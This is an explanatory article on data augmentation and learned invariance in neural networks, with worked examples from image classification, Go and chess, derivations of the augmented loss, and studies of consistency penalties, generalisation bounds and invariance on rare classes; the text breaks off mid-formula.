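# Data augmentation and approximate invariance: how it works, and when one augmentation for every input teaches a wrong invariance

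## What are invariance and data augmentation?

Data augmentation is a technique in machine learning that enlarges a training set with altered copies of the examples already in it. Someone who wants a neural network to recognise birds takes each labelled photograph, shifts it a little, mirrors it or changes its colours, and trains the network on the result with the label "bird" still attached. The usual aim is invariance: the network's output should stay the same when the input changes in one of these ways. Image classifiers commonly go through this kind of training, and so do models in chemistry, structural biology and robotics. (Statisticians use the same phrase for an unrelated trick in Bayesian computation.)

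Data augmentation relies on the assumption that the altered copy should have the same label as the original. This holds for a mirrored image of a bird, which still shows a bird, but not for a handwritten 6 turned upside down, which becomes a 9.

### Four quarter turns

A transformation is an operation that takes an input and returns another one, such as a rotation, a crop or a change of colour. A set of transformations is a group if applying any two in succession gives another member of the set, and each member has a partner in the set that undoes it. The clockwise rotations of a square image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. For example, turning by 180 degrees and then 270 makes 450, which is the same as 90. Many useful sets are not groups. Rotations of at most 15 degrees either way do not form one, because two turns of 10 degrees make one of 20, which is outside the set.

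If an image is two pixels by two and only the top-left pixel is bright, the four turns put the bright pixel top left, top right, bottom right and bottom left. These four images are the orbit of the original, the set of all versions of it that the group can produce. An orbit can be smaller than its group. If two diagonally opposite pixels are bright, the turns produce only two different images, and if all four are bright they produce one.

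*Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (King, Mixon and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions of invariance and equivariance. Let g·x be the result of applying the transformation g to the input x. A function f is invariant to a group if f(g·x) = f(x) for every input x and every g in the group. It is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x), so the output transforms in the same way as the input. On the tiny image, the number of bright pixels is invariant because it equals 1 on all four members of the orbit. The location of the bright pixel is equivariant because it turns with the image. The brightness of the top-left pixel is neither, because it is 1 on one member of the orbit and 0 on the other three. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the output does not change.

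The target function is the true rule from inputs to labels, which the network is supposed to learn from a finite number of examples. Its symmetries are properties of the task and do not depend on what the network learns. If the task is to count bright pixels, the target function is invariant to quarter turns, so every quarter turn is label-preserving on every image. If the task is to say whether the bright pixel is in the top row, a clockwise quarter turn that moves the pixel from top left to top right leaves the answer as "yes", but the same turn changes the answer to "no" when it moves the pixel from top right to bottom right. Whether a transformation preserves the label can therefore depend on the input.

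### The training loop

*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) describes data augmentation as a small change to ordinary gradient descent. Before training, the programmer chooses a probability distribution Q over transformations. Each training step then goes as follows.

1. Pick a small random batch of training examples, each an input x with its label y.
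2. For each example, draw a transformation g from Q.
3. Replace x by g·x and leave y alone.
4. Compute how the network's loss (its measure of error) on these altered examples changes with each parameter, and move the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it.

The update is θ ← θ − η · (average over the batch of ∇L(θ; g·x, y)), where θ denotes the parameters, η the step size and L the loss. Ordinary training is the same except that it uses x in place of g·x. Each new version of an image keeps the same label, so the updates favour parameters that give every version the same answer.

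The training program draws a new transformation each time it uses an example, so it doesn't need to store the altered copies. With 50,000 training images, 200 passes through the set yield up to ten million different inputs. When the group of transformations is small and finite, a programmer can instead write all the copies to disk before training, which literally enlarges the dataset.

Chen and colleagues ran a small demonstration on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They trained the same network without augmentation, with a left-right flip at probability one half, and with the flip plus a random crop, repeating the experiment 15 times. Augmentation raised test accuracy, and it helped most when they used only half of the training images.

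Augmentation is uniform when every input gets its transformation from the same distribution Q, whatever its class or content. This differs from full-group augmentation, which draws evenly from a group of transformations, and a rule can be one without being the other. Rotating every photograph by a random angle of at most 15 degrees is uniform, because all photographs get the same treatment, but it does not draw evenly from the group of rotations. Giving satellite pictures all four quarter turns with equal probability while leaving portraits upright draws evenly from a group for the satellite pictures, but it is not uniform. The ordinary left-right flip with probability one half is both, because flipping and doing nothing form a group of two.

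Data augmentation predates the deep learning boom. Chen and colleagues trace it back at least to Baird, who in 1992 built a generator that returned a randomly degraded version of an input image. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt stretched handwritten characters elastically in 2003, and Cireşan and colleagues used distorted digits to train a large handwriting recogniser in 2010. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning the standard method in computer vision, also used augmentation. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of the original paper, report that it had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million images. That is about 50 parameters per image, which suggests why extra data was useful.

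### Building the symmetry in, or teaching it

A network can also be designed to be invariant whatever its weights are. For quarter turns, the simplest design runs one network on all four turns of the image and keeps the largest of the four outputs. Turning the image changes only the order of the outputs, which doesn't affect the largest, so the result is exactly invariant even before training. King and colleagues describe a more refined version, in which equivariant layers apply rotated copies of each learned filter and a final pooling step discards the orientation. Convolutional networks do something similar for shifts by sliding the same filter across the whole image.

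Building invariance into the network leaves fewer functions to search through, which can reduce the data it needs. It also leaves fewer filters to learn. An ordinary network trained with rotational augmentation must learn edge detectors for many orientations, while a rotation-invariant network needs only one.

Most practitioners augment anyway, mainly because it is convenient. Augmentation needs only a few lines of code that transform the inputs and work with any network, whereas building a new symmetry into the architecture requires new layers. Augmentation also covers transformations that don't belong to any group. Cropping, for example, discards pixels, so no operation can undo it. King and colleagues point out that crops and elastic deformations are both awkward to express as the group actions that symmetric architectures depend on.

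Even in fields where researchers once insisted on exact symmetry, some now use augmentation instead. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) give AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor, as an example. AlphaFold 2 had equivariance built into its architecture, and AlphaFold 3 dropped it in favour of augmentation. The paper lists the usual complaints that exact equivariance is complicated to implement, hard to scale and too restrictive when the symmetry in the data is only approximate. The drawback of augmentation is that training covers a finite number of transformed views, and the learned symmetry is approximate too.

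(Between these two routes lie some hybrids. Lin and Levie (2025), in *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks*, discuss canonicalization, which turns each input to a standard pose before an ordinary network processes it.)

Klintebäck, Ortner and Silberman (2026), in *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models*, say it is still debated whether augmentation or an equivariant architecture gives the better network. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) collects earlier results on both sides. Quiroga and colleagues found no advantage for equivariant networks in image classification. Gerken and colleagues found a large advantage in segmenting images on a sphere, which shrank but did not disappear when the augmented networks were bigger and trained on more data.

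Some of this disagreement may come from unequal computation at test time. In the experiments of *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), a network augmented only during training missed its performance target for every rotation group of three or more elements, while the equivariant model stayed accurate. But the equivariant model in effect averaged over all rotated copies of the input for each prediction, and the augmented network processed only one. When the augmented network also averaged its predictions over the rotated copies, it matched the equivariant model.

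### Go, chess and shogi

Board games are a good example because their rules determine their symmetries. Rotating the board by a quarter turn or reflecting it does not change the rules of Go. The four rotations, each with or without a reflection, form a group of eight symmetries.

AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go only by playing against itself, used the game's symmetry under rotation and reflection. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each of the 361 points on the board, a probability for passing, and a number that estimates who will win. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list the symmetry among the few pieces of domain knowledge they supplied, and they augmented the training data with the rotations and reflections of each position.

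Suppose that in some position the program's lookahead search gives probability 0.7 to the point in row 4, column 3 and 0.3 to the centre of the board, and the player to move goes on to win. A clockwise quarter turn moves the point in row r, column c to row c, column 20 − r. The altered training example has the rotated stones as its input, 0.7 on row 3, column 16, 0.3 still on the centre, which no rotation moves, and the same winner. With the other rotations and reflections, one position gives eight examples in total.

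The label should stay the same only if it is invariant. The winner doesn't change when the board is turned, so the loop leaves that label alone. The best move is equivariant, meaning it turns with the board, so the loop has to turn that label too. Otherwise the network would learn to play on the wrong points.

AlphaGo Zero also used the symmetry during play. Each time the search evaluated a position, it applied one of the eight transformations at random, ran the network, and reversed the transformation on the suggested moves. Over many evaluations, this averages out the network's biases in any one orientation. The procedure would have made no difference if the network had been exactly symmetric.

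Go also has a symmetry that almost holds. Swapping the colours of all the stones would leave the game unchanged if not for komi, the points White receives for moving second (7.5 in AlphaGo Zero's matches). Silver and colleagues showed the network the board from the perspective of the player to move, and added an input for that player's colour so that the network could still take komi into account.

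Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) also made an early attempt to build symmetry into the architecture of a Go network, in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained networks to predict human players' moves, choosing one of the eight symmetric versions of the board at random when filling each batch, and also tried forcing every filter to be symmetric. Symmetric filters raised accuracy from 43.3% to 44.3% in a 3-layer network, but lowered it from 49.6% to 49.4% in a 6-layer network. A plausible reason is that the constraint is stronger than the game requires. The rules make the whole board symmetric, but a good player still has to notice local patterns that point in a particular direction, and a symmetric filter cannot tell one direction from another.

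AlphaZero, the successor program, also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess), where the symmetry fails. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that pawns only move forward and that castling differs between the kingside and the queenside. AlphaZero therefore "does not augment the training data" or transform positions during search.

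In a chess position, White might be winning because of a pawn on e7, one step from becoming a queen. Rotating the board by a half turn would move that pawn to d2, one of the squares where White's pawns start. Augmenting the data this way would keep the label "White wins", which would often be false.

AlphaZero did not use board symmetries even in Go, where they are valid. The later journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), reports that it still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, which had used the symmetries to generate eight times as much data. This is weak evidence that augmentation was useless in Go, because the two systems differed in other ways. AlphaZero updated one network continually, while AlphaGo Zero replaced its best player only after a clear win. AlphaZero also had plenty of examples,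 since 5,000 specialised processors were generating games.

Chess also has some symmetry. Once neither side can castle, a left-right mirror image of a position has exactly the same value as the original. If there are also no pawns on the board, all eight rotations and reflections preserve the value. A uniform augmentation rule must either mirror every position, including those where castling still matters, or mirror none.

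## How does training on transformed copies make a network invariant?

Invariance arises as a side effect of the quantity that the training loop minimises over many steps. Nothing in the loop measures invariance.

### The augmented loss

Let x_i and y_i be the i-th training input and its label, n the number of examples, f the network's output and L the loss. Ordinary training minimises the average of L(f(x_i), y_i) over the examples. Training with augmentation minimises

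(1/n) Σ_i E_g [ L(f(g·x_i), y_i) ],

where E_g is the average over transformations g, each weighted by how often the distribution Q produces it. This double average is the augmented loss. Chen and colleagues point out that the gradient in each step is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the augmented loss. A single step may go in a poor direction because of the copies it happened to use, but these errors cancel on average. So the loop descends on the average over all copies, although it handles only one copy of each example at a time.

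If Q draws evenly from a whole group, the inner average runs over the orbit of x_i. For the two-by-two image with one bright pixel, it is the mean of four losses, one for each corner. The mean is the same whichever of the four images was in the original dataset, because starting from another one only changes the order of the terms. With rotations of at most 15 degrees, the average covers only the part of the orbit near the original image, so it depends on the original angle.

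The squared loss shows most directly why this favours invariance. Let f̄(x) be the network's average output over the copies of x. Then

E_g (f(g·x) − y)² = (f̄(x) − y)² + Var_g f(g·x).

The left side is the augmented loss on one example. On the right, the first term is the squared error of the average output, and the second is the variance of the output across the copies. The variance is zero only when all copies get the same output. Suppose the label is 1 and the outputs on the four quarter turns are 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0. The average output is 0.8, which has a squared error of 0.04, and the variance is 0.02, so the augmented loss is 0.06. A network that gave 0.8 on every turn would have a loss of 0.04.

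Other losses don't split so neatly, but a similar result holds for every convex loss, including the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use. (A loss is convex if its graph, as a function of the output, never bends downward.) Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, prove that replacing a function by its average over the orbit never raises the augmented loss. So for any function that fits the augmented data, some invariant function fits at least as well. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find one, and experiments are needed to show how close real networks come.

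### Less noise in the loss

Augmentation also makes the training loss a better estimate of the loss on new data. Chen and colleagues prove this by splitting the variance of the loss across random inputs X into two parts:

Var L(X) = Var L̄(X) + E_X [ Var_g L(g·X) ].

Here L̄(X) is the average loss over the orbit of X. The first part is the variance between orbits, and the second is the average variance within an orbit. Averaging over the orbit removes the second part.

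Suppose a task has only four inputs, all equally common, that form two orbits of two. A fixed network has losses 0 and 2 on the first orbit and 4 and 6 on the second. The mean loss is 3 and the variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. The orbit averages are 1 and 5, which have a variance of 4. Within each orbit, each loss is 1 away from the orbit average, so the variance is 1. Augmentation removes this within-orbit variance, which reduces the total from 5 to 4 and leaves the mean at 3.

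With n independent examples, augmentation reduces the variance of the average loss from 5/n to 4/n, so 100 augmented examples estimate this network's loss as precisely as 125 ordinary ones. The gain depends on the network. If the losses were 0 and 6 on both orbits, all of the variance would be within orbits and augmentation would remove it. If the network were already invariant, there would be no variance within orbits to remove.

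The training loop only approximates the average over all transformed copies, so it achieves only part of the possible reduction in variance. If the loop has used k random copies of each example, the variance per example is 4 + 1/k, which is still 5 with one copy and 4.25 with four. The benefit therefore builds up over repeated passes through the data. Lyle and colleagues add that the randomness of the draws can cancel some of the gain. They also warn that reducing noise is not always better, because noisy gradients may help networks generalise.

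The variance result assumes that the data distribution is itself invariant, meaning that the pair (g·X, Y) is exactly as likely as (X, Y). This is a strong assumption, because all versions of an input must be equally common as well as share a label. Street photographs don't satisfy it for rotations. An upside-down house is still a house, but people rarely photograph houses that way. If only the inputs with losses 0 and 4 ever occurred in the example above, the true mean loss would be 2, but augmentation would estimate it as 3 however many examples there were.

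### A linear model

For a linear model one can compute the effect on the weights exactly. Let the model be f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose the true answer doesn't depend on the sign of x₂. The program flips that sign half the time. The average squared loss on an example is

½(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − y)² + ½(w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ − y)² = (w₁x₁ − y)² + w₂²x₂².

The cross terms cancel, leaving the loss of a model that ignores x₂ plus a penalty on w₂. The minimum is at w₂ = 0, which makes the model exactly invariant to the flip. The size of x₂ determines the strength of the penalty, so nobody has to choose it.

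If the program flips the sign with some other probability q, the cross term survives:

(w₁x₁ − y)² + 2(1 − 2q)·w₂x₂(w₁x₁ − y) + w₂²x₂².

When the sum of x₁x₂ over the training examples is zero, the best w₂ is 1 − 2q times its value from ordinary training. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ and there are two training examples with noisy labels, the input (1, 1) with label 1.4 and the input (1, −1) with label 0.6. Ordinary least squares sets w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.4, which fits the noisy labels exactly. Flipping the sign of x₂ a quarter of the time reduces w₂ to 0.2, and flipping it half the time reduces w₂ to 0. With q = ¼, training includes both versions of every input, but the model is still only partly invariant because one version appears more often than the other.

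Lyle and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the model is linear, the loss is strictly convex, the transformations act linearly on inputs that span the whole space, and Q draws evenly from the group, then the best weights are exactly invariant. If a weight vector minimises the augmented loss, the transformed weight vector does too, because the average covers the same copies in a different order. The loss has only one minimum under these conditions, so the two vectors are the same. The argument breaks down for deep networks, which have many minima, so transforming one good network may give a different good network.

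### Small transformations flatten the output

Unlike flips, rotations and shifts can be arbitrarily small. When they are small, augmentation acts as a penalty on the slope of the network's output.

Let t(x, a) be the input x rotated by a small angle a, where a is random with mean zero and variance σ². As a changes, the output changes roughly as f(t(x, a)) ≈ f(x) + a·s + ½a²·c. Here s is the slope of the output as the image rotates, and c is its curvature. Putting this into the squared loss and averaging over a gives, to leading order,

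(f(x) − y)² + σ²s² + σ²c·(f(x) − y).

The middle term is the penalty on the slope. The last term vanishes on average if the model is unbiased, meaning that f(x) equals the average label for inputs like x. *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning* (Leen, 1995) likewise found that for unbiased models, augmentation amounts to adding a penalty on changes in the output. For infinitesimal transformations, the strength of the penalty is the variance of the distortions, σ². If the angle is uniform between −15 and 15 degrees, σ² is 15²/3 = 75 square degrees. Halving the range to ±7.5 degrees reduces the penalty to a quarter of its strength.

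The slope penalty can also be imposed directly, without training on altered copies. Simard, Victorri and colleagues did this in *Tangent Prop* (1991) by adding μ·s² to the ordinary loss, where μ is an adjustable strength. To find the slope s for rotation, they rotate the image by a tiny angle, subtract the original pixel by pixel, and divide by the angle. The result is the tangent vector, the direction in which the image starts to change as it rotates. One extra pass through a linearised copy of the network then gives s. Slopes along different tangent vectors add up, so a network that is flat for horizontal and vertical shifts is also flat for diagonal ones.

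On a toy function with three plateaus, Simard and colleagues found that Tangent Prop needed about 1,300 passes through the training data to settle, while training on distorted copies needed about 8,000. They attribute the difference to redundancy, since a slightly distorted copy is nearly the same as the original and adds little information per step. Tangent Prop could also use a very large penalty weight μ. With distorted copies, the only way to strengthen the penalty is to enlarge the distortions, and in this task the correct output stayed constant only under small distortions. A one-dimensional toy problem doesn't show which method is faster for a modern network. In general, though, augmentation ties the strength of the penalty to the size of the transformation, while Tangent Prop lets the strength be set separately.

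However, a zero slope guarantees invariance only close to the training image. For example, an output equal to the cosine of the rotation angle has zero slope when the image is upright, but falls from 1 to −1 by the time the image is upside down. Simard, Le Cun and colleagues (1998), in *Transformation invariance in pattern recognition*, treat this limit as an advantage for handwriting, because it keeps a 6 distinct from a 9. Augmentation with large rotations evaluates the output at large angles directly, so the slope formula no longer describes its effect.

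The slope calculation also explains how augmentation relates to weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. If the program adds independent zero-mean noise of variance σ² to every input coordinate instead of rotating the input, the average squared loss of a linear model becomes (w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖², where the second term is the weight decay penalty. Noise therefore reduces the output's slope in every direction, while rotation reduces it only in the direction that a person has judged irrelevant to the answer.

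In *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, Hernández-García and König (2018) give evidence that this targeting matters. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on three image datasets, with and without augmentation and with and without weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training). Weight decay and dropout alone improved accuracy by 3.0% on average relative to a plain network. Flips and small shifts alone improved it by 8.5%, and combining them with weight decay and dropout improved it by 7.9%. The 3.0% slightly overstates the benefit of weight decay and dropout because it leaves out one network that did worse with them. The spread between networks was several percentage points, so the difference between 8.5% and 7.9% means little.

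### Comparing the copies with each other

Augmentation trains a network to give similar outputs for the transformed copies of an input only by giving the copies the same label. A consistency penalty compares the outputs directly, by adding a term to the loss that grows with the difference between the network's outputs on two or more altered versions of the same input.

With the squared loss, the augmented loss is the error of the average output plus the variance across copies. A consistency penalty only increases the weight on that variance. Adding λ times the squared difference between the outputs on two random copies raises the weight from 1 to 1 + 2λ, because the expected squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance. In the linear example with q = ¼, augmentation reduced w₂ from 0.4 to 0.2. Adding a consistency penalty with λ = 1 reduces it further, to 0.08.

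Classifiers output probabilities, so Botev, Bauer and De (2022), in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, measure the difference between the outputs on two copies with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions p and p′, this is KL(p‖p′) = Σ p·log(p/p′), summed over the classes. It is zero when the distributions are equal and grows as they separate. Swapping p and p′ changes its value, so Botev and colleagues average it over both orders and over all pairs of copies. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.6 on another. The average cross-entropy loss is about 0.31, and the penalty is about 0.27. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, which worked well in their tests, disagreement between the copies therefore adds almost as much to the total loss as the classification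 error does.

Botev and colleagues also compared three ways of using several copies of each image in one training step. The program can compute a loss for each copy and average the losses, which is ordinary augmentation with more copies. It can also average the predicted probabilities, or the raw scores from which the network computes them, and then compute a single loss. These last two methods define an exactly invariant predictor when the average covers all the copies. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, for one network on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and one on ImageNet (a large photo collection). Training used 16 copies per image on CIFAR-100 and 8 on ImageNet.

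| Dataset | Consistency penalty | Average the losses | Average the probabilities | Average the raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | no | 75.0 | 72.5 | 64.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | yes | 75.9 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet | no | 79.3 | 76.6 | 69.6 |
| ImageNet | yes | 80.1 | 80.4 | 80.4 |

With a single copy per image and no penalty, the accuracies were 74.1% and 78.2%. So averaging the raw scores gave much lower accuracy than using one copy, and the consistency penalty eliminated that loss.

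If the program averages the outputs before computing the loss, the average is invariant even when the network is not. In the linear example, the average of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ is w₁x₁ whatever w₂ is, so the loss does not push w₂ toward zero. In the formula for the squared loss, this method puts a weight of 0 on the variance.

That can't be the whole explanation, because averaging the losses still worked better when Botev and colleagues also averaged the predictions over several copies at test time, where a leftover w₂ would do no harm in the linear model. They conjecture that when training averages predictions over many copies, a few confident predictions dominate the average, so training does little to correct the others.

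This is compatible with the theorem of Lyle and colleagues, although they conclude that averaging over the orbit beats augmentation. Their theorem compares a given network with its own average, which supports averaging at test time, whereas Botev and colleagues compare networks trained in different ways. The experiments of Lyle and colleagues agree with those of Botev and colleagues. When Lyle and colleagues trained on clothing images using averages over a few random rotations, the loss of the individual outputs rose during training, and only the average stayed accurate.

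The penalty raised accuracy by about one percentage point over averaging the losses and made the predictions on different copies more alike. On CIFAR-100 the differences are much larger than the variation between five repeated runs, but on ImageNet each method was run only once. The large gap between the three kinds of averaging may depend on the architecture. Nabarro and colleagues had earlier reported that averaging probabilities or scores helped in a network with batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations using the rest of the batch). Botev and colleagues reproduced that result, but did not find the same benefit in their own networks, which have no such layers.

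Other researchers proposed similar penalties around the same time. Huang, Sankar and colleagues, in *DAIR*, add a simple loss term that compares pairs of copies. They intend it for language as well as images, since changing a person's name in a sentence often should not change the answer. Wang and Wu (2022) compare the popular variants in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, cite proofs that such penalties improve generalisation for linear regression and two-layer networks. They also cite work showing that augmentation steers training toward flatter minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and that this effect shrinks as the training set grows.

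### How far should the copies move?

Larger transformations teach a wider invariance, but they also make the training data less like the test data. Bouyahia and colleagues put both effects into one inequality. It bounds the generalisation gap, which here is the difference between the network's expected loss on new, unaltered data and its loss on the augmented training set. With n training examples and k random transformations, and in slightly simplified notation, the gap is at most

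R · [ √(2·KL(D‖D_aug)) + √(2·I(S;W)/n) + √(2·I(E;W)/k) ].

R measures how widely the loss can vary, and is ½ if the loss always lies between 0 and 1. D is the original data distribution and D_aug is the distribution after augmentation, so the first term measures how far augmentation has moved the data. I is mutual information, the amount of information one random quantity contains about another. The second term depends on how much information the final weights W contain about the training set S when training uses the loss averaged over transformations. The third depends on how much information the weights contain about the particular transformations E used in training, given the example (the exact formula averages this over the examples).

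The last two terms shrink if the weights depend less on particular examples and particular draws. The first term doesn't depend on the amount of data. Suppose every original photograph is upright, and the program rotates each one by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° with equal probability. An upright photograph is then a quarter as likely in the augmented data as in the original, so the KL divergence is log 4 ≈ 1.39. With R = ½, the first term is 0.83. For a loss that never exceeds 1, a bound of 0.83 is almost uninformative.

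The labels play no part in this calculation, because each rotated photograph keeps its original label. The first term measures only how unusual the copies are, so it would be just as large for a harmless rotation of a landscape as for a rotation that makes another picture's label wrong.

Bouyahia and colleagues define the group diameter to connect the bound to the strength of augmentation. The diameter is the average distance that a random transformation moves an input, for the input where that average is largest. For example, suppose the inputs are two-by-two images with brightness between 0 and 1, and the transformations are rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The average is largest for images with two adjacent pixels at 1 and the other two at 0. The rotations move such an image by 0, √2, 2 and √2, so the diameter is about 1.21.

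Under some smoothness conditions, the KL divergence is at most the diameter times the rate at which the data density changes along an orbit, divided by the smallest value of the augmented density. If the data are exactly invariant, the density doesn't change along orbits, so the divergence is zero however far the transformations move the inputs. Full rotations therefore need not increase the divergence for data with no preferred direction. Distance matters only when the data favour some versions of an input over others.

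For less symmetric data, the paper works out a simple case in which the data follow a bell curve with variance s² and augmentation adds random noise with variance t². In one dimension, the first term is about 0.07R when t² is a tenth of s², 0.44R when they are equal, and 1.22R when t² is ten times s². The term grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. For independent noise on the 784 pixels of an MNIST handwritten digit, it is 28 times larger, so even the weakest of these noise levels gives a bound of nearly 2R. The bound is therefore better for showing the direction of a change in error than for predicting the error itself.

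Bouyahia and colleagues conclude that moderate transformations are best, because stronger ones make the weights depend less on individual examples but shift the data further. They tested this by training convolutional networks on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images, with random rotations and shifts of increasing strength. The estimated bound followed the measured gap closely, but both rose steadily as augmentation got stronger. The bound's distribution-shift term dominated, while its two information terms stayed fairly stable. These experiments support the claim that strong augmentation has a drawback, but they show little of the benefit that is supposed to make moderate augmentation best.

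A larger gap doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy, because the gap compares two losses and a network can improve on both. Hernández-García and König tried a heavier set of transformations that they deliberately did not tune, with rotations, scaling, shearing and changes of contrast and brightness. It beat flips and small shifts on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not on ImageNet.

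## How close to invariant does an augmented network become?

Gradient descent on the augmented loss favours invariance without guaranteeing it, so researchers have to measure how invariant a trained network really is.

### Measuring invariance

The simplest way to measure invariance is to transform test images and check how often the predicted class stays the same. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) uses a version of this called orbit same prediction. For quarter turns, an orbit is the set of four orientations of an image, and the score is the number of these that get the same class as the unrotated image, averaged over the test set. The count includes the unrotated image, so a score of 4 means perfect agreement and a score of 1 means that every turn changes the prediction.

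Agreement ignores the network's confidence. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, use the expected KL divergence, or eKLD:

eKLD = E_x E_x′ [ KL( p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x′) ) ].

Here x is an input, x′ is a randomly transformed version of it, and p(·|x) denotes the class probabilities the network outputs for x. A perfectly invariant network has an eKLD of zero, and higher values mean less invariance. Averaging only over inputs from one class measures the network's invariance on that class.

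The two measures can give conflicting results. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the first class a probability of 0.9 on an image and 0.6 on the rotated image. The predicted class is the same, but the KL divergence is 0.23. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the predicted class changes, but the divergence is only 0.08.

Neither measure takes accuracy into account, so a network that puts every image in the same class is perfectly invariant even though it is useless. Gerken and Kessel guarded against this when they tested classifiers of bowel tissue on images unlike the training data. They adjusted the pixels of the test images until the untrained networks gave confident predictions spread across the classes.

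### Rare classes are less invariant

Zhou and colleagues asked whether a network that becomes invariant to rotation on common classes is also invariant to it on rare ones. They made three versions of Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. In one they rotated each image by a random angle, in another they replaced the black background with a random shade of grey, and in the third they thickened or thinned the strokes.

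Each image got a single transformation, fixed before training, unlike in augmentation. So for a class with five images, the network trained on only five angles, however long training lasted.

They then deleted images to make the class sizes very unequal. Each training set had 7,864 images, with 4,828 in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. Some characters might be harder than others, so they repeated this with 30 random orderings of the classes by size.

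On new test images, the networks were less invariant on smaller classes for all three transformations. This held for two network architectures and also with resampling, a standard remedy for unequal classes in which the program draws images from every class equally often late in training. Resampling made the networks more invariant overall, but a large gap remained between common and rare classes. A likely reason is that resampling repeats the same five rotated images and adds no new angles.

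Small classes had fewer distinct characters as well as fewer transformations, and either could have caused the gap. To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues built datasets in which every class started from five original images and larger classes differed only in having more transformed versions of them. The trend was the same, so the variety of transformations explains most of the gap.

These networks learned to ignore rotation mostly class by class, from the examples of each class, rather than as a general rule. Ordinary augmentation gets around this problem by generating unlimited transformed examples of every class, but only if the programmer can write the transformation as code. That is easy for rotation but hard for changing the scenery behind a dog.

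### Generative invariance transfer

Zhou and colleagues address this with generative invariance transfer (GIT). They train a generative network to learn how images in the dataset vary, then use its output to augment the rare classes.

Zhou and colleagues used MUNIT, an image-to-image translation network that normally converts one type of picture into another, such as outlines into photographs of handbags. They gave it the same dataset as both source and target. After training, it takes an image and a random "style" code and returns a variant of the image with, for example, different lighting or a different background. It never receives the class label, which encourages it to learn variations that apply to all classes. It can then apply what it learned from the common classes to the rare ones.

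The classifier's training loop is the usual one, except that the generative network replaces a hand-written transformation. In half of each batch, the program replaces an image with a generated variant, keeping the label, if the image's class has at most K training examples. K ranged from 20 to 500, depending on the dataset.

GIT uses the cutoff K because its generated images are worse than real ones. Without the cutoff, GIT made the networks much more invariant on the smallest classes but sometimes less invariant on the largest, which already had plenty of real variation.

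The table shows average accuracy across classes, in percent. All the networks used resampling and a loss function designed for classes of unequal size. "True transformation" means ordinary augmentation with the transformation that Zhou and colleagues used to build the dataset, which is known only for the altered characters.

| Dataset | No GIT | GIT | True transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, varied backgrounds | 54.1 | 58.9 | 54.5 |
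| Characters, varied stroke width | 50.4 | 56.8 | 60.4 |
| German traffic signs | 77.3 | 81.4 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.7 | 78.8 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.2 | 44.4 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 20.5 | 22.0 | – |

GIT did better than the true transformation on backgrounds, perhaps because the generative network also learned natural variations in handwriting. It did worse on stroke width. The gains on photographs were modest, and there were none on iNaturalist, a collection with 8,142 species. Zhou and colleagues suspect that varying so many kinds of image without changing the species requires a more powerful generative network.

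With the standard cross-entropy loss, RandAugment, a ready-made set of random image transformations, did better than GIT on both CIFAR datasets (78.8% against 77.3% on CIFAR-10, and 45.5% against 42.7% on CIFAR-100). With the specialised loss, GIT was about one percentage point better on both. So GIT is most useful where nobody has a good list of transformations.

Zhou and colleagues didn't try GIT on rotation because they knew of no MUNIT-like network that had learned to rotate images. The method also assumes that the same variations are harmless in every class, so it cannot transfer a transformation that is valid only for some classes.

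### How many transformations are enough?

Some groups are far too large to cover completely. A list of 20 numbers has 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so if the answer doesn't depend on the order, full augmentation would need that many copies of each example.

Far fewer are enough to get the statistical benefit, as Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, prove for a simple type of estimator. The estimator picks a function from a space with r adjustable coefficients. Within that space, the invariant functions need only r_inv coefficients. Without augmentation, the average squared error from having only n examples is proportional to r/n. With the whole group, it is proportional to r_inv/n. If the program instead draws a random set S of transformations and applies all of them to every example, the error is at most a constant times

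r_inv/n + r/(n|S|),

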